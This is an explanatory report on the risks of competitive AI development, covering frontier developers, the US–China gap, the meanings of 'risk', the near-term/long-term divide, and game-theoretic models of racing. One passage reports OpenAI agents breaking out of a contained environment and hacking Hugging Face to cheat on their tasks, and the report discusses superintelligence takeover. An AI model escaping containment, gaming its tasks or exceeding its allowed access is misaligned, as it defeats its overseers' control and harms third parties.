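# Near-Term and Long-Term Risks of Competitive AI Development

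## AI competition and the risks attributed to it

An AI race is competition between companies or states in which each gains by developing or deploying artificial intelligence before its rivals. Researchers, officials and some AI company leaders blame this competition for harms that vary widely in severity and certainty, from products released with too little testing to war, loss of control over AI and human extinction. Judging whether competition deserves the blame requires knowing who is competing, what they hope to win, how close they are to one another, and what people mean by "risk".

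### Who competes, and for what

The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks for users. The United States has few frontier developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. Some are large technology companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. Others are younger, such as DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese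 chips.

Three or four American companies could in principle agree on a common pace, and their heads called for a slowdown in September 2026. But such an agreement would leave out the whole Chinese industry, where Gul sees companies competing with one another as hard as with foreign rivals. Gul also argues that American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, while Chinese companies care more about practical uses. This is a commentator's generalization, and Chinese developers also compete for the top of the rankings. ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.

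Companies compete for customers, partly on price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and charges 20 percent less for it than for its predecessor, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models. Customers also switch quickly. According to Gul, within twelve months of launch, models from the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

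AI companies also compete for investment, and investors seem to pay far more for a company's future position than for its present sales. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at $65 billion by mid-July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. These figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars each, although OpenAI's chief executive has said that safety concerns will delay its sale. Companies spend the money they raise on computing power and on the few researchers who know how to train models at this scale, whom they try to hire away from one another.

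Governments also have a stake in AI competition. The United States and its allies have cut China off from some of the most advanced chips and from the machines that make them, and Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. The Trump administration has directed CAISI, a center within the standards agency NIST, to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. NIST describes the center as part of its efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI".

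Governments want AI partly for military advantage. A model that finds flaws in software can help defend a country's networks or attack another's. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Claude and GPT could make it easier to find such flaws and turn them into weapons. The economic stake is at least as large. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2027. At that level of spending, a commercial setback for a few developers would probably hurt the whole American economy, which gives the government a reason to want them to keep going.

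### How close the competitors are in late 2026

Thin margins separate the leading American AI developers. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. OpenAI's model scored five points higher than its predecessor, enough to put it ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to state, because most published estimates compare closed models with open-weight models rather than American models with Chinese ones. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers pay for access. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, the gap between the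 two kinds of model is a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and the other 29 days had passed since then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

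Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its researcher Barry finds a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a new Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI works for one of the competitors, so its estimate calls for some caution, but it concerns an older model and does not contradict the others.

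The choice of tests also affects the result. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60 percent of the index. Developers cannot train a model on answers they have never seen, which may explain some of the change, though the index also has new coding and science tasks.

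All these figures are for models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap in computing power is much wider. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Because the American lead in released models is a matter of months, the Americans can tell themselves that a delay would do them serious harm. The Chinese can tell themselves the same because they have less hardware with which to catch up.

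### What "risk" means

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four meanings of the word, all of them common in writing about AI. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, as when someone lists a takeover by power-seeking AI among the risks of the technology. It can be the cause of such an event, and in that sense insufficient testing is a risk. It can be a probability, as in the statement that a chatbot has a 5 percent risk of answering a question wrongly. Or it can be the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. Kasirzadeh's example here is a medical chatbot. If the chance of wrong advice is 1 percent, and wrong advice costs $500,000 on average in liability claims, the risk is

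0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation.

People who use the word "risk" differently can seem to disagree when they do not. One person calls the risk of extinction from AI small, meaning that it is unlikely. Another calls it the biggest risk of all, meaning that its probability times its severity is higher than for anything else. Both can be right, because an unlikely event can still have a high expected toll. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, the same as an event that is certain to kill 100. Whether anyone ought to treat the two alike is a separate question. Calculating an expected toll also requires a probability. Insurers can look up how often doctors give wrong advice, but Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented events are scarce or unreliable.

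Safety engineers distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of potential harm. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus is a hazard even on a computer that nobody can reach. How much risk it poses depends on who can get access to it, what they want and which safeguards are in place. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class competition, which does not fit neatly into either category, as a risk amplifier, a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe. Their main example is the pressure to release a system before its developer has tested it adequately. On this view, competition causes harm only in combination with something else, such as a flaw in the model or a person who wants to misuse it.

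Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of a million deaths or comparable damage, but writers draw the line in very different places. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10 percent of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. They count everyone affected, including survivors. One of their examples, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of humanity at the time, so it meets their threshold only if the sick count along with the dead. They also include mass unemployment and the failure of democratic institutions. A stated probability of "catastrophe" therefore means little unless the reader knows which threshold the author used.

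Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. This includes some futures in which people survive. Grey and Segerie, for example, count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. A catastrophe is not existential if humanity can recover from it, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its population. With most technologies, people learn from accidents and make the next version safer, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to apply the lesson. Some researchers conclude that preventing such events deserves priority even when their probability is low.

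Many accounts of existential risk from AI involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No released model is superintelligent in this sense, but some US government texts now use the term for all AI. For example, recent NIST titles include guidance on responding to incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", where NIST would previously have written "AI". An American official who refers to superintelligence in late 2026 may well mean existing AI, such as an ordinary chatbot.

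### From dearer phones to loss of control

The harms that people attribute to the AI race run from the immediate to the speculative, and five examples mark out the range:

- Developers racing to build data centers buy up memory chips, and phones and computers become dearer for everyone else.
- A company hurries out a chatbot to match a rival's, without testing it properly, and the chatbot gives some users dangerous advice.
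- AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, break into an organization's computers with no person directing the attack.
- One company or government gains such a lead in AI that courts, voters and competitors can no longer restrain it.
- A developer builds a superintelligence in haste, it acts against people's interests, and nobody can correct or stop it.

Commentators usually call the risks at the top of this list near-term and those at the bottom long-term, though the meaning of these labels is disputed. The cyberattack shows why the order is only approximate. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on the tasks they had been given. Martin judges that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology", which would make the incident a small example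 of the last item on the list as well as the third. Such an attack does not require the very best models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input and for about $1,000 each. Extreme concentration of power and loss of control over a superintelligence remain projections, and the case for taking them seriously rests on argument and on early signs of this kind.

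Anyone deciding what to do about the five risks needs to know what competition adds to each, how they compare, and how to set priorities among them. Some of the harms could occur without competition. A company with no rivals might still buy up the world's memory chips, and a criminal could misuse a model that its developer had built without rushing. The risks are hard to compare because one costs every phone buyer a modest sum, while another may never happen but could end human history. Priorities can't be based only on the size of each risk, because a given effort may do more to reduce a smaller risk than the largest one.

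## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

When people sort the harms of the AI race into near-term and long-term, they usually mean more than timing, because each label has also come to stand for a group of researchers. The labels spread during a dispute over what AI researchers ought to worry about, and they still have some associations with that dispute.

### How the labels came to name two camps

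Worry about superintelligence is almost as old as the field of AI. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) begins with I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would leave human intelligence far behind. Human-level AI then did not arrive when early researchers had predicted, and most of the field turned to narrow systems that each did one job. Scientists who talked about more ambitious AI could lose some respectability.

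Two developments reopened the argument in the 2010s. Deep learning, the technique behind today's models, began to work well enough for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, so people had real systems to worry about. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine much cleverer than people might destroy humanity. Several celebrities repeated the warning, which irritated many AI researchers.

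The irritation was plain by 2016, when the White House held four symposia on AI. Conn (2016), who watched all four for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks, recalled in *Transcript* how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in the New York Times that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) made the case at more length, noting that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI without an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. One example was software that judges used to predict reoffending, which ProPublica had found was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones.

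Baum called the two sides presentists and futurists. Many presentists were scientists who distrusted anything they couldn't test, and others cared about discrimination or jobs. Some futurists wanted to build human-level AI, while others reasoned that future lives count as much as present ones and that there could be far more of them. Baum found it ironic that the belief in equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to treat today's racial bias as a minor matter. He wanted the two sides to unite around concern for society, but the division lasted. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) complained of still hearing that superintelligence distracted from some "real" problem. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers"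 and called the perceived disconnect a mistake. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, doubted the gulf, calling it "alleged".

The camps are now more often called AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, assigns bias, deepfakes, privacy, copyright and energy use to ethics, and says safety deals mainly with AI that could compete with humanity for control. Häggström, a mathematician whose own work leans towards safety, stresses that the boundary is loose. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two fields' papers and does find differences in vocabulary. Terms for catastrophic risk appear only in safety papers, while algorithmic management of workers and unequal climate effects come up almost entirely in ethics papers.

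### Four dimensions under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected definitions of the two labels and found that they did not match. A guide to AI policy by Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because this definition uses time for near-term issues but technological progress for long-term ones, a harm that people face today and that better AI will make much worse falls under both.

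According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the labels combine four separate dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the issue comes from existing AI or from much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society come at once or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the issue fairly well or can only speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether the concern is with harms of every size or only with very large ones.

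All four dimensions are spectrums. For example, AI can be somewhat more advanced than today's, and an effect can arrive in eight years. "Near" and "long" can refer to either capabilities or impacts, while certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose one kind of problem over another. The dimensions are partly related, because anyone looking for the largest possible effects has to accept some speculation. But a problem's position on one dimension differs from its position on another often enough to matter, as the five cases below show. The placements are rough judgments.

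| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Existing AI, often quite simple | At once, though a lost job can hold back a whole career | Fairly high, since auditors can test the tool | Limited for each person, large in total if many employers use it |
| A chatbot that harms a vulnerable user | Existing AI | Within days or months | Fairly high that it happens, lower on how much the chatbot contributed | As grave as a death, but usually one person at a time |
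| An AI-run cyberattack | Existing AI, with more advanced AI making it worse | Now and over the next few years | High for small attacks, low for a national disaster | From stolen files to failing hospitals and power grids |
| Surveillance that entrenches a regime | Existing AI may be enough | Begins now and could last for generations | High that governments watch people, low that a regime becomes permanent | A whole population, and existential if nobody could ever remove the regime |
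| Takeover by superintelligence | Far beyond existing AI | Date unknown, effects permanent | Low | Extinction or permanent loss of control |

The hiring tool and the chatbot are typical examples of near-term issues. Takeover by superintelligence is a typical long-term issue, except that it might happen soon.

The cyberattack and the surveillance fit neither label. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI-run attacks already happen, but none has shut down a country's hospitals, and nobody knows how likely that is. Someone who calls cyberattacks "near-term" is right about the technology and the date but may miss how bad the harm could become. Surveillance tools such as cameras, face recognition and software that reads messages also exist already. If they let a government find its opponents before those opponents can organize, the government might stay in power for decades longer than it otherwise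 would.

### Why the lasting effects of present AI get overlooked

Surveillance of this kind is one of many ways existing AI could have effects that outlast it. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether unfair algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and whether software that uses personal data is changing what people expect to keep private. They worry that researchers neglect such questions, which is why their own research is largely in this area. Usually, people who study existing AI look at its immediate effects, and people who think about the distant future study advanced AI, so neither group is responsible for studying the distant effects of existing AI.

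The habits of each camp make the neglect worse. An undated essay from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, points out that work on present problems tends to follow publicized mistakes. Researchers took up algorithmic bias after reports about unfair parole scores, and data privacy after a hospital passed patient records to Google's DeepMind. A slow change in who holds wealth or power may never produce such a scandal. Futurists have a different reason to overlook it. Baum notes that, in their view, a present injustice deserves attention only if it changes humanity's long-run course, and most present injustices probably don't.

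But small harms can add up. The Cambridge essay describes how biased algorithms, job losses and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much greater global inequality. This is close to the idea of accumulative risk, in which many lesser harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Such effects are hard to study because nobody can tell early on which will last, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to reverse them. The essay therefore recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, at problems that are not yet entrenched but that current trends can help predict.

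Some presentists had themselves asked for research that looked further ahead. Crawford and Calo complained that companies could try out AI on the public "without sustained research on medium- or even near-term effects". Dividing the field into two camps makes this part of their article easy to miss.

### Etzioni, Bostrom and the date of superintelligence

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 193 fellows of the main American AI association received Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and were asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years,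 and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey had not asked about threats at all. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the experts in his own surveys had given too little weight to late dates. He argued that superintelligence might be disastrous whenever it came, and that making it safe could take so long that people had to start early. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring catastrophic climate change because it is more than 25 years away.

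So Etzioni and Bostrom hardly disagreed about the date. Prunkl and Whittlestone see the exchange as a case of two people misled by the idea of opposing camps. They think the two really disagreed about how important the risk was and how much anyone could reduce it by working on it in 2016.

Etzioni's side had a better argument than the survey. If nobody knows what superintelligence will look like, early work on its safety may be wasted. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had made this point a year before, comparing worry about superintelligence to fear of overpopulation on Mars when no one had set foot there. Unlike Bostrom's point, Ng's depends on timing, because research on a technology gets easier as the technology comes closer. A person could accept that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and still think that 2016 was too early to do much about it. That position is much harder to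 hold in 2026, when researchers can study systems that break out of test environments and attack other people's computers.

### When "long-term" could mean five years

Estimates of the time until very advanced AI arrives have shortened a great deal since that exchange. Häggström recalls that as late as 2020 and 2021 forecasters usually spoke of decades, and that the most ambitious analysis of the period gave a median of about thirty years. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström proposes dropping the word "long-term" because using it for something that leading experts think may happen this decade "invites confusion". Experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

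If such forecasts are even roughly right, "near-term" and "long-term" no longer separate the risks by date. Five years is within the planning of most companies and governments, and it is the lower end of what Prunkl and Whittlestone called the medium term. The risks still differ in certainty and extremity, but the two terms are poor names for those differences. An auditor can measure bias in a hiring tool, while nobody has seen a takeover by superintelligence.

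Shorter forecasts also give more people a reason to care. Part of the futurist case rested on the value of future generations, and readers who felt no strong duty to people not yet born could dismiss that part. But a catastrophe in 2030 would kill people who are alive now. Someone who cares only about present people, or mainly about the worst off among them, might still give it a low priority, but would need a different argument, such as that the forecasts are wrong.

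A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in five years is weak evidence, because the event would be unprecedented, and a reader who distrusts the forecast can reasonably still think of superintelligence as remote. "Long-term" also has one sound use that doesn't depend on forecasts, which is to describe how long the consequences last. Extinction is permanent whether it happens in 2030 or 2130. Prunkl and Whittlestone advise writers to say which meaning they have in mind.

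In an AI race, a risk can become near-term in date while remaining long-term in every other respect. If competition makes AI advance faster, harms from very advanced AI would come sooner, but they would be no smaller, and people would have less time to understand them.

### How separate the two communities are

Complaints about the split were long based on anecdote. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) tried to measure it using co-authorship records. The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both. The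 study labeled researchers in the same way, using the keywords in everything they had written.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links stayed within one community, well above the roughly 50 percent expected if people chose co-authors without regard to field. The share is lower for each group taken separately, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a link between the groups counts in both groups' totals. These percentages imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join a safety author to an ethics author.

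Some of the excess comes from the method. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers, which makes their labels more alike. Under this method, an author whose work is purely about safety cannot have a co-author whose work is purely about ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels or links they had shuffled at random, but this does not remove the effect.

The sorting also depends heavily on the choice of keywords. "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom" are on the safety list, while "job automation" and "disinformation" are on the ethics list, so two papers on the effects of AI competition could land in different camps. "Explainability" counts as safety and "transparency" as ethics, though many researchers use the words almost interchangeably. Half of the authors with two or more papers matched keywords from both lists. Either the camps overlap more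 than the headline figure suggests, or the keywords are too broad to tell them apart.

Roytburg and Miller also report that the connections between the camps depend on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of the bridges to 5 percent of papers, but their detailed results rank authors, not papers. The 5 percent of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 percent. This concentration therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, since a few prolific authors connect the whole network, as in many fields.

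Distance within the network gives a similarly mixed result. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random, so the divide has some effect. But only 15 percent of pairs of ethics authors are that close. By this measure, ethics researchers are scattered and slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

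The study covers only conferences. It leaves out journals, preprints and the company reports in which frontier developers publish much of their safety work. It also can't show who reads whom. The split is probably real, but it is less clean than the figure of 83.1 percent suggests.

### Which beliefs divide people

Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest several beliefs that could explain the different priorities. Some are moral, such as a special duty to people alive today or to the worst off. Others are about facts, especially how fast AI will advance, how severe each harm would be, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for AI that does not exist yet.

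*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) looks for the sources of disagreement about AI risk in the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. The version revised in September 2026 covers nearly 500 episodes. Language models summarized what each guest had said about AI risk and broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which they disagreed. Where one disagreement followed from another, the models marked the underlying one as the root.

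In disputes about existential risk, causal claims made up 40 percent of the roots of disagreement but only 29 percent of the premises. Forecasts made up 26 percent of the roots and 11 percent of the premises. Current or past facts and value judgments caused less disagreement than their share of the premises would predict. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way and use good systems against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep modifying itself, and points out that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Disputes over jobs followed the same pattern, with forecasts even more prominent. Values seemed to play a larger part in disputes over AI companions, where guests differed on what a real relationship is, but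 the sample was too small to be sure.

The study's design limits how much this result can show. Podcast guests are not a random sample of any group, and a guest who wants to sound reasonable may prefer arguing about forecasts to arguing about values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later step, which used models to identify where two people disagreed.

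More importantly, Truong and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, not the near-term camp with the long-term camp. A researcher who studies biased hiring tools may be as gloomy about AI as one who fears superintelligence. Truong and colleagues also instructed the models not to count differences of emphasis as disagreements, and a dispute over priorities is largely a difference of emphasis. In one pair, Ng argued that talk of aligning superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs, while the economist Paul Krugman argued that automation is no worse a threat than earlier economic shifts. The models at first marked the two as incompatible but then could find no premise on which they clashed, because Ng was talking about which problems deserve attention and Krugman about how fast jobs were disappearing. The study is therefore good evidence that people who disagree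 about whether AI will cause a catastrophe disagree mainly about how the technology will behave. It does not show whether values divide people who disagree about what to work on.

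## How competition makes AI development riskier

Testing an AI model takes time, researchers and computing power that its developer could use to build the next one. A company without rivals that tests for an extra month earns its money a month later, but a company with rivals may never earn it, because customers, investors and researchers can go to whoever releases first. Every rival has the same reason to test a little less than the others, so the usual amount of testing falls. Users and bystanders suffer much of the harm from a badly tested model, and companies don't have to subtract those losses from their profits.

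Whether this reasoning leads a company to rush depends on how much the company would lose in a disaster and whether holding back would prevent one.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to take care or to rush. If both take care, each earns 3 units of profit. If both rush, each earns only 1, since both have spent money to move faster and neither has gained an advantage. If only one rushes, it wins most of the market and earns 4, while the careful company earns 0.

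Rushing can also cause a disaster. Let p be the chance that one company's rushing causes one, and L the amount it would cost each of the two companies. Both lose because a scandal at one AI company can drive customers away from the whole industry. Each company that rushes therefore adds an expected loss of pL for both companies. The table gives company A's result first, then company B's.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
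|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | −pL, 4 − pL |
| **A rushes** | 4 − pL, −pL | 1 − 2pL, 1 − 2pL |

If B takes care, A gets 3 for care and 4 − pL for rushing. If B rushes, A gets −pL for care and 1 − 2pL for rushing. Either way, rushing changes A's result by 1 − pL, so A prefers care only if pL exceeds 1. The same is true for B.

When pL is below 1, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does best by rushing, but both end up worse off than if both had taken care. With pL at 0.5, for example, both rush and each gets 1 − 1 = 0, though each could have had 3. Together they get 6 if both take care, 4 − 2pL if one rushes and 2 − 4pL if both do, so taking care is better for the pair at any value of pL, even if rushing were perfectly safe.

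This calculation leaves out losses to the public. If a disaster would also cause the public a loss of X, each company that rushes adds pX to the expected public loss, but A's choice still depends only on whether pL exceeds 1. A court or legislature can change that by making the company pay for some of the public's losses, which moves part of X into L.

The example works differently for small harms and for catastrophes. Let one unit be $100 million, and suppose a hastily released chatbot has a 50 percent chance of causing a scandal that costs each company $20 million. Then pL is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and both companies rush. Even a very likely harm may not deter companies if it costs them little.

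Now suppose each company is worth $50 billion, or 500 units, and a catastrophe would destroy both companies and kill a million people. Each company takes care only if it puts p above 1 in 500. If both think the chance is 1 in 1,000, pL is 0.5 and both rush, which adds 2,000 expected deaths that neither company counts. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so L is capped even though the damage to everyone else has no limit. The people who run the company might die too, which may be why some of them worry more than its potential financial losses would justify. Because such a catastrophe has never happened, each company has to rely on its own opinion of p. A company that puts p at 1 in 1,000 will rush even if its rival puts it at 1 in 100 and holds back, so the most optimistic company determines how fast development goes.

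### If a rival may cause the disaster anyway

In this example, each company's haste adds to the danger separately. This is roughly accurate for present harms, since a company that tests its chatbot properly protects its own users. It is less accurate for a takeover by superintelligence, because one careless developer would be enough to cause it.

Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is p if either company rushes, and no higher if both do. Against a careful rival, A still gets 3 for care and 4 − pL for rushing. Against a rushing rival, A gets −pL for care and 1 − pL for rushing. Here the expected loss is the same whether or not A rushes, so rushing is better however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a more elaborate model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

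With pL at 2, for instance, each company wants to take care if the other does and to rush if the other rushes. Each gets 3 if both take care and −1 if both rush. Neither would gain by rushing while the other takes care, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop, after which they can't start again. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know their rival is rational, the race always ends. It goes at least as far as a monopolist would go, and at most as far as a firm would go if it wrongly assumed its rival would advance no further.

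When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each gains little by stopping first, and both may race until disaster. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. With more trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with very high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is also tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

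### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race, in which the first team to finish gets a very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
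- **µ** shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is high, skill matters more.
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

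The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose every team chooses the same s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

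s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity both lower s, and a greater role for skill raises it.

The other two cases need longer calculations. With µ at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
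| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk wherever there was any. Going from two teams to five raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. Only a weak team takes risks in that situation, and it is less likely to win against four other teams than against one.

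Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead can take every precaution. Late 2026 looks most like the bottom row of the table, because capability rankings are public and the margins between the leading American developers are thin.

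These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e. The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down and bring it no customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally. That fits extinction much better than a faulty product, which usually hurts its maker more than the other teams. The model does show which way each factor pushes the risk when winning matters a great deal and caution slows teams down.

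### Why companies might run a race they expect to lose by

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole shifts toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

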